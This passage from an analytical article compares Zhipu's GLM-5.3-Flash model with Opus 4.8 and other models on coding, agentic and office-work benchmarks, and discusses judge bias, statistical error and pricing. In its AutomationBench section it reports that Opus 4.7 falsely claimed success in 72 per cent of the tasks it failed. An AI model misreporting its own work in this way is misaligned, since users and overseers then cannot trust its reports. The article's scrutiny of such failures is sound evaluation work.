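Chance is a less likely explanation for the deficit. With one hundred tasks, the standard error of the difference is at most about 6.8 points, and partial credit usually makes it smaller. The deficit is about twice that maximum.

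Other Chinese models also trail Opus 4.8 on NL2Repo. In the *GLM-5.3* card, Zhipu also listed Kimi K3 at 58.0, DeepSeek-V4 Pro at 61.1 and Qwen3.8-Max at 55.9, so models from four Chinese companies were at least eight points behind Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, like GLM-5.3-Flash, beat Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE. One possible reason is that a model can follow an existing project's structure and conventions in DeepSWE, but has to design the whole project itself in NL2Repo. The published results do not show whether Opus 4.8 is unusually good at that or its score comes from easier conditions.

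GLM-5.3-Flash scored 7.4 points higher than GLM-5.2, closing about a third of the gap to Opus 4.8. There is less reason to consider GLM-5.3-Flash and Opus 4.8 equivalent for building a large program from a specification than for changing existing code.

### Z.ai Code Bench

Zhipu claims in Chinese that GLM-5.3-Flash is on a par with Opus 4.8 at programming, based on its in-house test, Z.ai Code Bench. Zhipu ran version 1.0 of the test in Claude Code 2.1.207. At max effort, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29.0, compared with 29.5 for Opus 4.8. Zhipu also states in its documentation that GLM-5.3-Flash clearly beat GLM-5.2 at every effort level.

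The table has no score for GLM-5.2, but one can be estimated from Zhipu's other figures. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 34.5 per cent at max effort. Zhipu described GLM-5.3 as a 50 per cent improvement over GLM-5.2, which would put GLM-5.2 at about 23 per cent. GLM-5.3-Flash would then be six points ahead of GLM-5.2 and have closed nearly all of the gap to Opus 4.8.

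GLM-5.3 also used fewer tokens than Opus 4.8, about 75,000 compared with 120,000. Claude Fable 5 scored 39.5 per cent with 57,000. GLM-5.3's lower token use does not establish that GLM-5.3-Flash is equally efficient.

Qubrid AI's *GLM-5.3-Flash Benchmarks* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot repeat the test. Keeping the tasks private stops other companies from training on them, but Zhipu can still score each new version of its own models during development and keep the changes that raise the score, even if it never trains on the tasks. Its models may therefore improve faster on this test than on other programming work.

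However, Fable 5 scores five points higher than GLM-5.3 on Zhipu's test, which uses Anthropic's harness. This makes the scores more credible, though they are still Zhipu's measurements of its own product.

The half-point gap to Opus 4.8 is too small to interpret. If the scores are shares of tasks solved in single runs, the test would need about 66,000 tasks for a gap that size to reach two standard errors. Zhipu can reasonably call the models close on this test, but one private benchmark is not enough to support calling them "on a par" in programming ability generally.

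### How close the models are overall

Zhipu claims in English that GLM-5.3-Flash approaches Opus 4.8 "overall", which suggests some kind of average. Across the three public coding tests, GLM-5.2 averages 58.7, GLM-5.3-Flash 68.0 and Opus 4.8 70.9. GLM-5.3-Flash is 2.9 points behind Opus 4.8, compared with 12.2 for GLM-5.2. More than half of that improvement comes from DeepSWE.

The average also depends heavily on whether NL2Repo is included. GLM-5.3-Flash leads Opus 4.8 by 73.9 to 71.5 without it, as in Zhipu's chart, but Opus 4.8 leads when it is added. Neither average is the correct one, because there is no set rule for how much each test should count. A user who mostly maintains existing software might reasonably give NL2Repo little weight.

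GLM-5.3-Flash scored higher than GLM-5.2 on all three public tests and, according to Zhipu, on the company's private test. The lead is convincing on DeepSWE, plausible on NL2Repo and too small to be conclusive on Terminal-Bench.

Two other closed models in the table, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash, cost less than Opus 4.8 and scored higher than both it and GLM-5.3-Flash on Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE. Gemini led GLM-5.3-Flash by only 1.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 1.9 on DeepSWE, but cost five times as much per input token and 7.5 times as much per output token.

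## 26 August 2026: Zhipu's results on tool use and office work

Zhipu's launch table lists five more tests under the heading "Agentic". They cover work outside programming, such as updating customer records, preparing business documents and answering expert questions with the help of tools. GLM-5.3-Flash scored higher than Opus 4.8 on three of the five, a better showing against that model than in coding.

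| Test | GLM-5.3-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.7 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Vision-Exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench v1.0.6 | 48.8 | 26.2 | 41.0 | 37.2 | 52.3 | 38.8 |
| Toolathlon Verified | 78.4 | 59.9 | 76.2 | unclear | unclear | 75.9 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 1773 | 1504 | 1582 | 1571 | 1527 | 1675 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 26.3 | 20.4 | 27.0 | 28.0 | – | 27.3 |
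| Humanity's Last Exam with tools | 55.3 | 54.7 | 57.9 | – | – | 55.1 |

Some reprints of the table drop its empty cells, so a score can end up under the wrong model. *How to Use GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026), a guide from the slide-making company Tosea.ai, transcribes Zhipu's chart column by column and shows which model each score belongs to, except in the Toolathlon Verified row, which the chart omits. For that row, Eden AI prints five scores for six models. The *GLM-5.3* model card confirms 59.9 for GLM-5.2 and 76.2 for Opus 4.8, and the 75.9 between them is DeepSeek's. The fifth score, 74.9, is lower than GLM-5.3-Flash's and belongs to either GPT-5.6 Terra or Gemini 3.7 Flash.

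### AutomationBench

Many office routines involve several programs. When a salesperson closes a deal, someone may have to update the customer database, look up a rule in an old email and notify the right colleagues. Zapier, a company that connects business applications, based AutomationBench on routines its customers wanted to automate. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes 600 public tasks, 100 each in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources.

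The model works in a simulated company with 47 applications and has two tools. One searches the applications' technical documentation by keyword and returns the five closest matches. The other sends a command to an application. The applications accept about 500 commands in total, so finding the right one is part of the task. The model has up to 50 steps and cannot ask for clarification.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* includes a sales task in full. The model learns that the company has closed a deal with Meridian Corp and has to mark the deal as won and notify the right team. The customer database contains three companies with similar names, each with its own "Platform Deal". One spreadsheet has two exchange rates for the euro and another has two tiers for the customer, and in both cases the newer entry is correct. The €120,000 deal is therefore worth $156,000, and Meridian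 Corp is an Enterprise customer. The rule for choosing the team is in an email that the model has to find. According to the same email, the model must also notify a second team if the customer has a serious support case open. There is such a case, but it is filed under Meridian's parent company.

When the model stops, a program runs six checks. The correct deal must be marked as won, and the executive and support-escalation teams must each have received an email with the right amount and tier. Three other teams must not have received the notice, so a model can't pass by writing to everyone. The model scores zero on the task if any check fails.

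The program checks only the records and emails the model leaves behind, not the model's own account of its work. This matters because models often report success when they have failed. Shepard and Salimans found that Opus 4.7, the version before Opus 4.8, falsely reported success in 72 per cent of the tasks it failed. To check whether the tasks were solvable, they also gave models hints about which commands to use. Even small models then scored between 80 and 100 per cent, so much of the difficulty lies in finding the right information and commands.

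GLM-5.3-Flash's score of 48.8 per cent corresponds to 293 of the 600 public tasks, 47 more than Opus 4.8 and 136 more than GLM-5.2. The standard error of the difference from Opus 4.8 is about 2.9 points, so the lead of 7.8 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 3.7 Flash's lead over GLM-5.3-Flash is about 21 tasks, which is little more than one standard error.

These figures are based on the assumption that all the models attempted the public tasks. Zapier keeps a harder private set for its own leaderboard, and EvalScope's *AutomationBench*, a guide to running the test, calls public scores "directional" for that reason. Zhipu's figures are consistent with the public set, since Zhipu listed Claude Fable 5 at 46.2 per cent, while the newer Fable 5.1 scored 31.4 per cent on the private set, even with help from another model.

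A developer could also train a model on the public tasks, and Zapier describes how to use the benchmark as a training environment, with the share of checks passed as the reward. There is no evidence that Zhipu did this. But GLM-5.3 scored 48.2 on AutomationBench, 22 points more than GLM-5.2, with the same base model, so most of the improvement in GLM-5.3-Flash probably also comes from Zhipu's newer post-training. That training may have taught the models to handle business software in general, or mainly the kinds of traps that Zapier uses.

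Zapier generated the tasks with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then made them harder where existing models solved them too easily. Shepard and Salimans inspected only samples of the tasks, and acknowledge that some may be unrealistic or impossible. Such tasks would lower every model's score, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### Toolathlon Verified

Toolathlon, short for "Tool Decathlon", also requires work across several applications, but with a wider mix of software. *The Tool Decathlon* describes 108 tasks with 32 applications and 604 tools. The applications range from Google Calendar and the note-taking program Notion to BigQuery, a database service for very large datasets, and Kubernetes, which manages programs running on many servers. A task takes about 20 rounds on average, and automatic checks determine whether the model succeeded.

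Zhipu obtained its scores through the benchmark's official evaluation service, according to the *GLM-5.3* card. It therefore did not have to build its own version of the test or choose a harness for its competitors, which makes this row one of the fairer comparisons in the table.

If the Verified version still has 108 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash's 2.2-point lead over Opus 4.8 equals between two and three tasks. Averaging three runs reduces the effect of luck within each task, but a different selection of 108 tasks could easily put Opus 4.8 ahead. The 18.5-point gain over GLM-5.2 equals 20 tasks, which is about three standard errors even on the more cautious assumption that each model was run only once.

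### GDPval-AA v2

GLM-5.3-Flash had its most striking result on GDPval-AA v2, the only row that Artificial Analysis produced. The tasks come from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional work. According to Epoch AI, GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and a task takes an expert seven hours on average. Most tasks call for a file that a client or manager could use, such as a report, spreadsheet or presentation. Artificial Analysis uses the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published.

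Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page shows one of them, a job for the sound technician of a touring band. The model has to draw a stage plot, a one-page plan of where each venue should put the microphones, amplifiers and loudspeakers. The band has five members. The drummer sings but does not use earphones, and wants a floor speaker at the ten o'clock position. The bass player also brings an accordion and an acoustic guitar, and each needs its own connection box. The model must list all the inputs and outputs at the top of the page, number the speakers counterclockwise from stage right, and submit the plan as a PDF.

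Every model runs in Stirrup, a harness that Artificial Analysis wrote. The model can run code, search the web and open web pages, and has up to 250 turns to produce its files. Models that accept images can also view them, including images of their own work.

A language model drawn from a panel of three ranks pairs of submissions, without an answer key and without seeing which models produced them. These rankings determine the Elo ratings. Artificial Analysis (2026) set the scale in June so that human performance is 1000.

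GLM-5.3-Flash had a rating of 1773 and Opus 4.8 had 1582, a difference of 191 points. The expected share of wins for GLM-5.3-Flash is therefore

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−191/400)) ≈ 0.75

or 75 per cent. Against GLM-5.2 the lead is 269 points, and the same formula gives 82 per cent. Opus 4.8 would still win one comparison in four, so the lead is an average over many tasks and does not mean that GLM-5.3-Flash is better at every kind of office work.

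The leading models' ratings on the later leaderboard have margins of error of 18 to 27 points. If both August ratings had a margin of 25 points, the margin for the difference would be about 35 points, and the expected share of wins would be between 71 and 79 per cent. The lead is therefore unlikely to be the result of too few comparisons.

Ratings also change as Artificial Analysis adds new models and comparisons, so only ratings from the same date give a fair comparison. Opus 4.8 had 1638 points in June, 1588 in the *GLM-5.3* card of 14 August and 1582 in the GLM-5.3-Flash table twelve days later. Using the June rating would reduce the lead to 135 points and the expected share of wins to 68 per cent.

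GLM-5.3-Flash can check an image of a finished document for overlapping labels or text that runs off the page, which GLM-5.2 can't do because it reads only text. Zhipu's documentation presents this self-checking as one of the model's strengths. But GLM-5.3, which also reads only text, had a rating of 1769, almost the same as GLM-5.3-Flash. Vision therefore can't be the main reason for Zhipu's progress on this test, although GLM-5.3-Flash may rely on it more.

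### What model judges reward

The band's technician could test a stage plot by setting up the equipment. A model judge has only the files, and it may rank a clean drawing with good icons above a plainer one with correctly numbered speakers. Model judges can also rank work higher for length, confident summaries or a style close to their own. Some of this is legitimate, since clients care how a document looks, but a single ranking doesn't show how much of a win came from presentation rather than correct content.

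In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's own test of business documents, judges check specific requirements one by one and compare the quality of the analysis and the presentation separately. GDPval-AA v2 has no such breakdown, so GLM-5.3-Flash's lead could come from better content, better presentation or both.

In June, Artificial Analysis introduced a panel of three judges to reduce one known bias in GDPval-AA. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, made all the comparisons in the first version. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Artificial Analysis reported that it had tested this judge for a preference for its own answers. The panel makes the ratings less dependent on any one model's preferences, but it does not remove preferences that all three judges share.

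Zhipu's result is unlikely to be due to judges preferring their own companies' models. The AA-Briefcase judges come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If the GDPval-AA v2 panel is similar, any such preference should have helped Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash, yet GLM-5.3-Flash was at least 190 points ahead of each of them.

In the original GDPval, a human expert in the field compares a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. LabIndex, a site that describes benchmarks, reports that these graders agree only about 66 to 71 per cent of the time and calls this a known weakness. This suggests that many pairs have no obvious winner, but the figure is for the original benchmark, so it does not show how often the panel's choices match those of experts.

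Disagreement alone would not invalidate the ratings. If a judge sometimes chooses more or less at random, the errors are split evenly between the two models, which moves the share of wins towards one half and makes the ratings understate the real difference. A consistent preference, such as one for attractive slides, does not average out over more comparisons. It would inflate the rating of any model trained to make attractive slides.

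The human baseline is a further reason for caution. A rating of 1773 against a human rating of 1000 implies that GLM-5.3-Flash would win about 99 per cent of comparisons with human work. GLM-5.2, the lowest-rated model in the table, would win 95 per cent. Such high win rates on tasks that take professionals a day could reflect the judges' preferences as well as the models' abilities. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, criticised the test the day after its release for relying on AI judges and an unclear human rating. Comparisons between models still depend on the judges, though not on the human baseline.

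The GDPval-AA v2 result is good evidence that strong language models rate GLM-5.3-Flash's documents above those of Opus 4.8. It is still uncertain whether experts in the 44 occupations would agree three times out of four.

### The two "last exams"

GLM-5.3-Flash scored lower than Opus 4.8 on the other two tests. One of them, Agents' Last Exam, has the lowest scores in the group, with every model in the table between 20 and 28 per cent. According to the *GLM-5.3* card, Zhipu ran a command-line version with 105 tasks in Claude Code at max effort. Each task has its own container and a default time limit of four hours, although some allow up to eight. The benchmark's official graders score the results.

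GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.7 points below Opus 4.8, which is less than one task is worth. With so few tasks, the standard error of the difference could be as high as six points. GLM-5.3-Flash, Opus 4.8, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Terra scored within 1.7 points of one another, so the test hardly separates them.

Zhipu had published different scores for the two older models twelve days earlier. The *GLM-5.3* card gives GLM-5.2 a score of 23.8 instead of 20.4, and Opus 4.8 a score of 25.7 instead of 27.0. With the earlier figures, GLM-5.3-Flash would be slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 instead of slightly behind, and its gain over GLM-5.2 would shrink from 5.9 points to 2.5. The reason for the change is unclear. Zhipu may have repeated the runs or used a different version of the test.

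Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-checked questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, each with a definite answer. Zhipu counts it among its agentic tests because the model may use tools, though the footnote does not list them. The model could write up to 163,840 tokens per answer and work with up to 300,000 tokens of context. According to Qubrid AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the answers were correct. Judging is less subjective here than in GDPval-AA v2 because the judge compares each answer with a known solution.

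With 2,500 questions, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.4 points. GLM-5.3-Flash's 0.6-point lead over GLM-5.2 is therefore too small to count as an improvement, even though it fits the claim that the new model wins every comparison. Opus 4.8's 2.6-point lead is nearly two standard errors, so it is more likely to be real.

### Tool use and knowledge

GLM-5.3-Flash improved most over GLM-5.2 on AutomationBench, Toolathlon Verified and GDPval-AA v2. In all three, a model has to find information, use software and produce a finished result. On Humanity's Last Exam, where knowledge and reasoning about difficult subjects matter more, it hardly improved.

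The same division appears between GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.3. Flash has less than half as many active parameters, yet it scored 5.4 points higher on Toolathlon Verified and about the same on AutomationBench and GDPval-AA v2. On Humanity's Last Exam, GLM-5.3 scored 62.5 and Flash 55.3, a gap of about five standard errors. The larger model probably retains more specialist knowledge, while post-training can teach a smaller one to search, check and use tools almost as well. Their different base models could also explain part of the gap.

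For a company choosing between GLM-5.3-Flash and Opus 4.8, this distinction matters more than the average score. GLM-5.3-Flash is a plausible replacement in routine work where the company's files contain the necessary facts. There is less support for using it on questions that require deep expertise and have no reference material.

Gemini 3.7 Flash has the highest AutomationBench score in the table but is 246 Elo points below GLM-5.3-Flash on GDPval-AA v2, so it would be expected to win only about one in five comparisons between them. The two tests cover similar kinds of office work, but AutomationBench checks for exact changes to records, while GDPval-AA v2 ranks documents by a judge's preferences. DeepSeek's model, which has a similar input price to GLM-5.3-Flash, scored well below it on both tests but almost the same on the two exams.

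### Zhipu's choice of rivals and tests

Eden AI objects that Zhipu chose both the tests and the model to compare against. Zhipu's main comparison was with Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had already released the newer Claude Opus 5 in July. In the *GLM-5.3* card, Zhipu had included stronger competitors, such as Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. For GLM-5.3-Flash, it replaced these with GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which are closer to that model in price.

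| Test | GLM-5.3-Flash | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench v1.0.6 | 48.8 | 46.2 | 45.8 | 46.7 |
| Toolathlon Verified | 78.4 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 1773 | 1743 | 1730 | 1682 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 26.3 | 23.8 | 28.6 | 27.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools | 55.3 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 59.8 |

Adding these competitors back would not have hurt GLM-5.3-Flash on most of the agentic tests. It scored higher than all three on AutomationBench, Toolathlon Verified and GDPval-AA v2, although several of the leads are small and the Elo ratings are twelve days apart. On Humanity's Last Exam, it trailed Opus 4.8 by only 2.6 points but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by more than eight, so comparing it with Opus 4.8 instead concealed its main weakness in this group.

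Fable 5 did much better than GLM-5.3-Flash on DeepSWE, scoring 69.7 to 63.4, and on Zhipu's own coding test, so the agentic results don't show that GLM-5.3-Flash is stronger in general. The agentic tests measure some abilities that Zhipu has clearly trained well.

The six tests in Zhipu's chart support its wording. GLM-5.3-Flash scored higher than GLM-5.2 on all six, though the differences on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Humanity's Last Exam are small enough that they could be due to chance. Against Opus 4.8, it won three and lost three, losing by no more than 2.6 points. "Approaches" is a modest description of these results, largely because of the leads on AutomationBench and GDPval-AA v2. GLM-5.3-Flash also beat Opus 4.8 on five of the six vision tests in the full table.

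Zhipu's choice of tests is harder to defend than its choice of rivals. The *GLM-5.3* card included results for Terminal-Bench 3.0, FrontierSWE, SWE-Marathon and PostTrainBench, but the GLM-5.3-Flash table has none of them. GLM-5.2 was far behind Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and SWE-Marathon. Such tests are slow and expensive, so Zhipu may not have run them for a cheaper model. Without them, the launch results don't show whether GLM-5.3-Flash can keep up with Opus 4.8 on projects that take many hours.

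## Late August 2026: an outside evaluator finds a tie with Opus 4.8

On release day, Artificial Analysis posted on X that GLM-5.3-Flash scored 57 on its Intelligence Index at a cost of nine cents per task, as quoted by the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026). Zhipu already knew the score, since its launch statement, which DoNews reported about three hours before that post, also gives 57. The statement adds that Opus 4.8, which it calls Anthropic's most popular model, had the same score.

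Artificial Analysis must therefore have tested the model before its release, as it had done with Claude Opus 5 in July. Early testing lets a model's maker see the score before deciding whether to advertise it, though it doesn't make the measurement less independent.

| Model (max effort) | Intelligence Index 4.1.1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | $2.34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | $0.68 |
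| GLM-5.3-Flash | 57 | $0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57 | $1.80 (July, version 4.1) |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | $0.44 |

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports the figures for Opus 5, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3-Flash beat GLM-5.2 by four points and matched Opus 4.8, which supports Zhipu's claim. The scores are rounded, though, so two models on 57 can be almost a point apart.

GLM-5.2 was also no longer hard to beat. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted on 17 August that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52, one point less than GLM-5.2. The Qwen model has 27 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as GLM-5.3-Flash.

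### What the index contained

Version 4.1.1 had been in use since 6 August. It changed how Artificial Analysis graded some answers but kept the tests of version 4.1, whose weights it had published in June. The last column shows GLM-5.2's results at that time, from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026).

| Test | What the model does | Weight | GLM-5.2 in June |
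|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | produces office documents | 20% | 1524 Elo |
| τ³-Bench Banking | serves simulated bank customers | 14% | 27% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | works at a command line | 16% | 78% |
| SciCode | writes code for scientific problems | 8% | 50% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | answers expert questions | 12% | 40% |
| GPQA Diamond | answers graduate-level science questions | 6% | 89% |
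| CritPt | solves research problems in physics | 6% | 21% |
| AA-LCR | reasons over long documents | 6% | 71% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | recalls facts | 8% | – |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | declines to answer when it doesn't know | 4% | – |

The first two tests are agentic and the next two are coding. Together, the four make up 58 per cent of the index, and the other 42 per cent measures knowledge, science and reading. The index is therefore broader than Zhipu's English claim, which covers only coding and agentic benchmarks. The index also leaves out DeepSWE, AutomationBench and Toolathlon, where Zhipu had reported some of its largest gains over GLM-5.2.

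Two of Artificial Analysis's June scores for GLM-5.2 can be compared with Zhipu's own. It measured 78 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against Zhipu's 81.0, and 89 per cent on GPQA Diamond, against Zhipu's 91.2. Zhipu's figures look slightly generous rather than wrong, and different time limits and harnesses could explain gaps of this size.

### Where GLM-5.3-Flash gained and lost

GLM-5.3-Flash had its clearest advantage on GDPval-AA v2, the most heavily weighted test in the index, where it was rated 191 points above Opus 4.8 and 269 above GLM-5.2. Because it only tied with Opus 4.8 overall, it must have done somewhat worse than Opus 4.8 on the rest of the index, unless rounding hides a difference in their overall scores.

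The size of that deficit depends on how Artificial Analysis converts an Elo rating into a score out of 100, and GLM-5.2's June results allow a rough estimate. Its seven percentage scores in the table, multiplied by their weights, add up to

0.14 × 27 + 0.16 × 78 + 0.08 × 50 + 0.12 × 40 + 0.06 × (89 + 21 + 71) ≈ 36

of its 51 points. The other 15 must come from GDPval-AA v2 and the two AA-Omniscience measures. A scale on which 500 Elo counts as zero and 2500 as 100 would give GLM-5.2 about ten points for GDPval-AA v2 and leave five for AA-Omniscience, out of a possible 12. That is plausible, though other scales would fit too.

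On this scale, 100 Elo points equal one point on the index, so GLM-5.3-Flash led Opus 4.8 by about 1.9 index points on GDPval-AA v2. It lost about as many on the other tests, which make up 80 per cent of the index, trailing by an average of a little over two points per test. An evaluator who gave office documents less weight would probably have put Opus 4.8 slightly ahead.

By the same estimate, GDPval-AA v2 accounts for about 2.7 of the four points between GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2. The improvement on the other tests would then average less than two points. Terminal-Bench 2.1 would add only half a point to the index even if Artificial Analysis found the same 3.3-point gain as Zhipu.

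GLM-5.3-Flash most likely lost points to Opus 4.8 on factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in May that Opus 4.8 answered 46.6 per cent of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 35.9 per cent, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined. At the June weights, these two results add 6.3 points to Opus 4.8's score, compared with the estimated five for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3-Flash has fewer parameters for storing facts than GLM-5.2, although its newer training data may partly compensate.

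The comparison with GLM-5.3 also suggests that GLM-5.3-Flash is weaker on knowledge. The two models had almost the same GDPval-AA v2 rating, so the larger model's three-point lead on the index came from the other tests. In Zhipu's own results, GLM-5.3 scored 7.2 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. A similar gap on the index's version of the exam would account for nearly one of the three points.

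### Why the older scores differ

Opus 4.8 scored 61.4 on Artificial Analysis's index in May, 56 in June and 57 in August. The scores differ because Artificial Analysis changed the index twice, while the model stayed the same.

The May score comes from version 4.0, which Artificial Analysis introduced in January. The best models then scored 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. By May, newer models had left much less room for improvement on the index.

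In June, version 4.1 replaced three tests, gave agentic work more weight and dropped IFBench, which Artificial Analysis considered saturated. Removing a test on which every strong model does well lowers their averages. τ³-Bench Banking, a hard test on which GLM-5.2 scored 27 per cent, replaced an older customer-service test. GDPval-AA also got a new scale, which changed Opus 4.8's rating from 1890 to 1638. Opus 4.8 still had the highest score of any model available to customers that month.

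The August changes were smaller. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), version 4.1.1 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to grade Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience, replacing three older models. It also included a corrected version of τ³-Bench Banking, whose old grader had sometimes marked a model wrong after the model had run into a problem and recovered.

Most models moved by less than a point. Opus 4.8 went from 56 to 57, but the actual change may be only a few tenths of a point because the scores are rounded. GLM-5.2 rose from 51 to 53 and Opus 5 from 61 to 63, which are increases of at least one point even allowing for rounding.

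Comparing scores from different versions is misleading, and only the August scores come from the same version. GLM-5.3-Flash's 57 is six points above GLM-5.2's June score but only four points above its August score. The same 57 would look like a one-point lead over Opus 4.8's June score, or a four-point deficit against its May score.

The tie was current for nine days, until Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its index to version 4.2 on 4 September. It acknowledged that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. The new version dropped GPQA Diamond, which was saturated, and added two harder tests, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. AA-Briefcase has projects containing thousands of source files. GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, consists of professional questions about 100 documents totalling 4,592 pages. A model gets credit for a GDP.pdf task only if its answer meets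 every criterion set by experts.

Version 4.2 also gave tests with private tasks or answers 40 per cent of the weight, double their previous share. In August, only AA-Omniscience and CritPt were private in this way, so any developer could have trained on the tasks in about four-fifths of the index. There is no evidence that Zhipu did so, but the tie depends mostly on public tests. Zhipu ranked sixth among developers on version 4.2, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. Artificial Analysis reports that GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 on version 4.3, which is harder still.

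### Equal intelligence at one-fortieth of the price

Zhipu's Chinese slogan for the model was "same intelligence, one-fortieth of the price". The index supports the claim of equal intelligence, at least as an average over that month's tests. The price claim refers to list prices.

Zhipu also offered a 50 per cent launch discount. Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology news outlet, gives GLM-5.3-Flash's full prices in China as 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 2.8 yuan per million output tokens. These are a tenth of GLM-5.3's prices, or a twentieth with the discount. At full list price, Opus 4.8 costs 33 times as much as GLM-5.3-Flash for input and 50 times as much for output. The discount would double both ratios.

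Artificial Analysis measured a smaller difference in cost. Opus 4.8 at max effort cost $1.78 per task in June and $1.80 in July, both on version 4.1. GLM-5.3-Flash cost $0.09 at full price on version 4.1.1, about one-twentieth as much. The half-price offer would have lowered that to about $0.045, or one-fortieth of the Opus 4.8 cost.

The difference comes mainly from the discounted rate for repeated text, which makes up most of an agent's session. Anthropic charges $0.50 per million tokens of repeated text, only 17 times the rate for GLM-5.3-Flash.

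Consider-free comparisons depend on the mix of tokens. A task in which a model rereads two million tokens of its session, reads 100,000 new ones and writes 40,000 would cost 9.5 cents with GLM-5.3-Flash (6, 1.5 and 2 cents respectively). It would cost $2.50 with Opus 4.8 ($1.00, $0.50 and $1.00), or 26 times as much. If GLM-5.3-Flash needed 30 per cent more tokens of each kind to finish the same task, Opus 4.8 would cost 20 times as much. For a single difficult question with a long answer and nothing to reread, it would cost close to 50 times as much.

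Artificial Analysis defined cost per task in June as the total bill divided by the number of tasks, but its page on GLM-5.3-Flash now describes a weighted average. The weighted average fits the published figures better, because dividing GLM-5.2's $868 bill by the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam alone would give 35 cents, less than the published 46. If the weights are those of the index, long agentic jobs count for more than they would in a plain average.

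### Tokens, steps and speed

Zhipu also promised that GLM-5.3-Flash would cost a tenth as much as GLM-5.2, and the measured saving was smaller here too. GLM-5.2 cost 44 to 46 cents per task, about five times as much as GLM-5.3-Flash, although its list prices are about nine times as high. The total bills below help explain the difference. The GLM-5.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (max)*, and the GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash figures come from its August measurements.

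| Model | Output tokens | Total bill | Cost of output | Cost of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (version 4.1) | 140 million | $868 | $616 | $252 |
| GLM-5.3 (version 4.1.1) | 170 million | $1,239 | $748 | $491 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (version 4.1.1) | 150 million | $138 | $75 | $63 |

The last two columns are calculated from list prices. GLM-5.3-Flash produced only slightly more output than GLM-5.2, but its input cost a quarter as much, rather than the ninth that the difference in prices alone would give. It probably processed about twice as much input, by taking more steps or keeping longer records of its work, unless the service charged full price for more of it. GLM-5.3 shows the same pattern, since its input cost nearly twice as much as GLM-5.2's at the same prices. The newer post-training seems to make both models work longer on each task, which may partly explain their higher scores.

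Opus 4.8 at max effort was also an expensive model to compare against, since in June it cost more per task than any other available model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored within a point of it for $0.99 per task, 11 times what GLM-5.3-Flash later cost. By July, Anthropic's own Opus 5, at two of its lower effort levels, outperformed Opus 4.8 for less money, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). A customer switching from GPT-5.5, or from Opus 5 at those levels, would save less than the slogan suggests.

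GLM-5.3-Flash remains much cheaper in every comparison. Artificial Analysis placed it on the Pareto frontier for score and cost, meaning no other model the firm had tested scored at least as well at a lower cost per task. Qubrid AI reports that Artificial Analysis scored the model in line with GPT-5.6 Terra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

GLM-5.3-Flash was slower, however. Artificial Analysis measured about 50 tokens per second, according to Eden AI, compared with a median of 67 for similar models and 112 for GLM-5.2 in June. GLM-5.2 wrote an average of 43,000 tokens per task. At 112 tokens per second, that takes 6.4 minutes, the same time Artificial Analysis reported for Opus 4.8. If GLM-5.3-Flash wrote as much per task, it would need about 14 minutes, not counting the time its tools take to run. A programmer waiting for each answer would notice the delay, but it matters little for a job that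 runs overnight. Speed varies between hosts, so customers can look for a faster one.

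## September to December 2026: the same evaluator moves to harder tests

GLM-5.3-Flash scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in August and 28 in November. The score fell because Artificial Analysis replaced many of the tests in the index with harder ones. Other models' scores fell too.

| Index version | GLM-5.3-Flash | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
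| 4.1.1 (August) | 57 | 60 | 53 | 57 | 63 |
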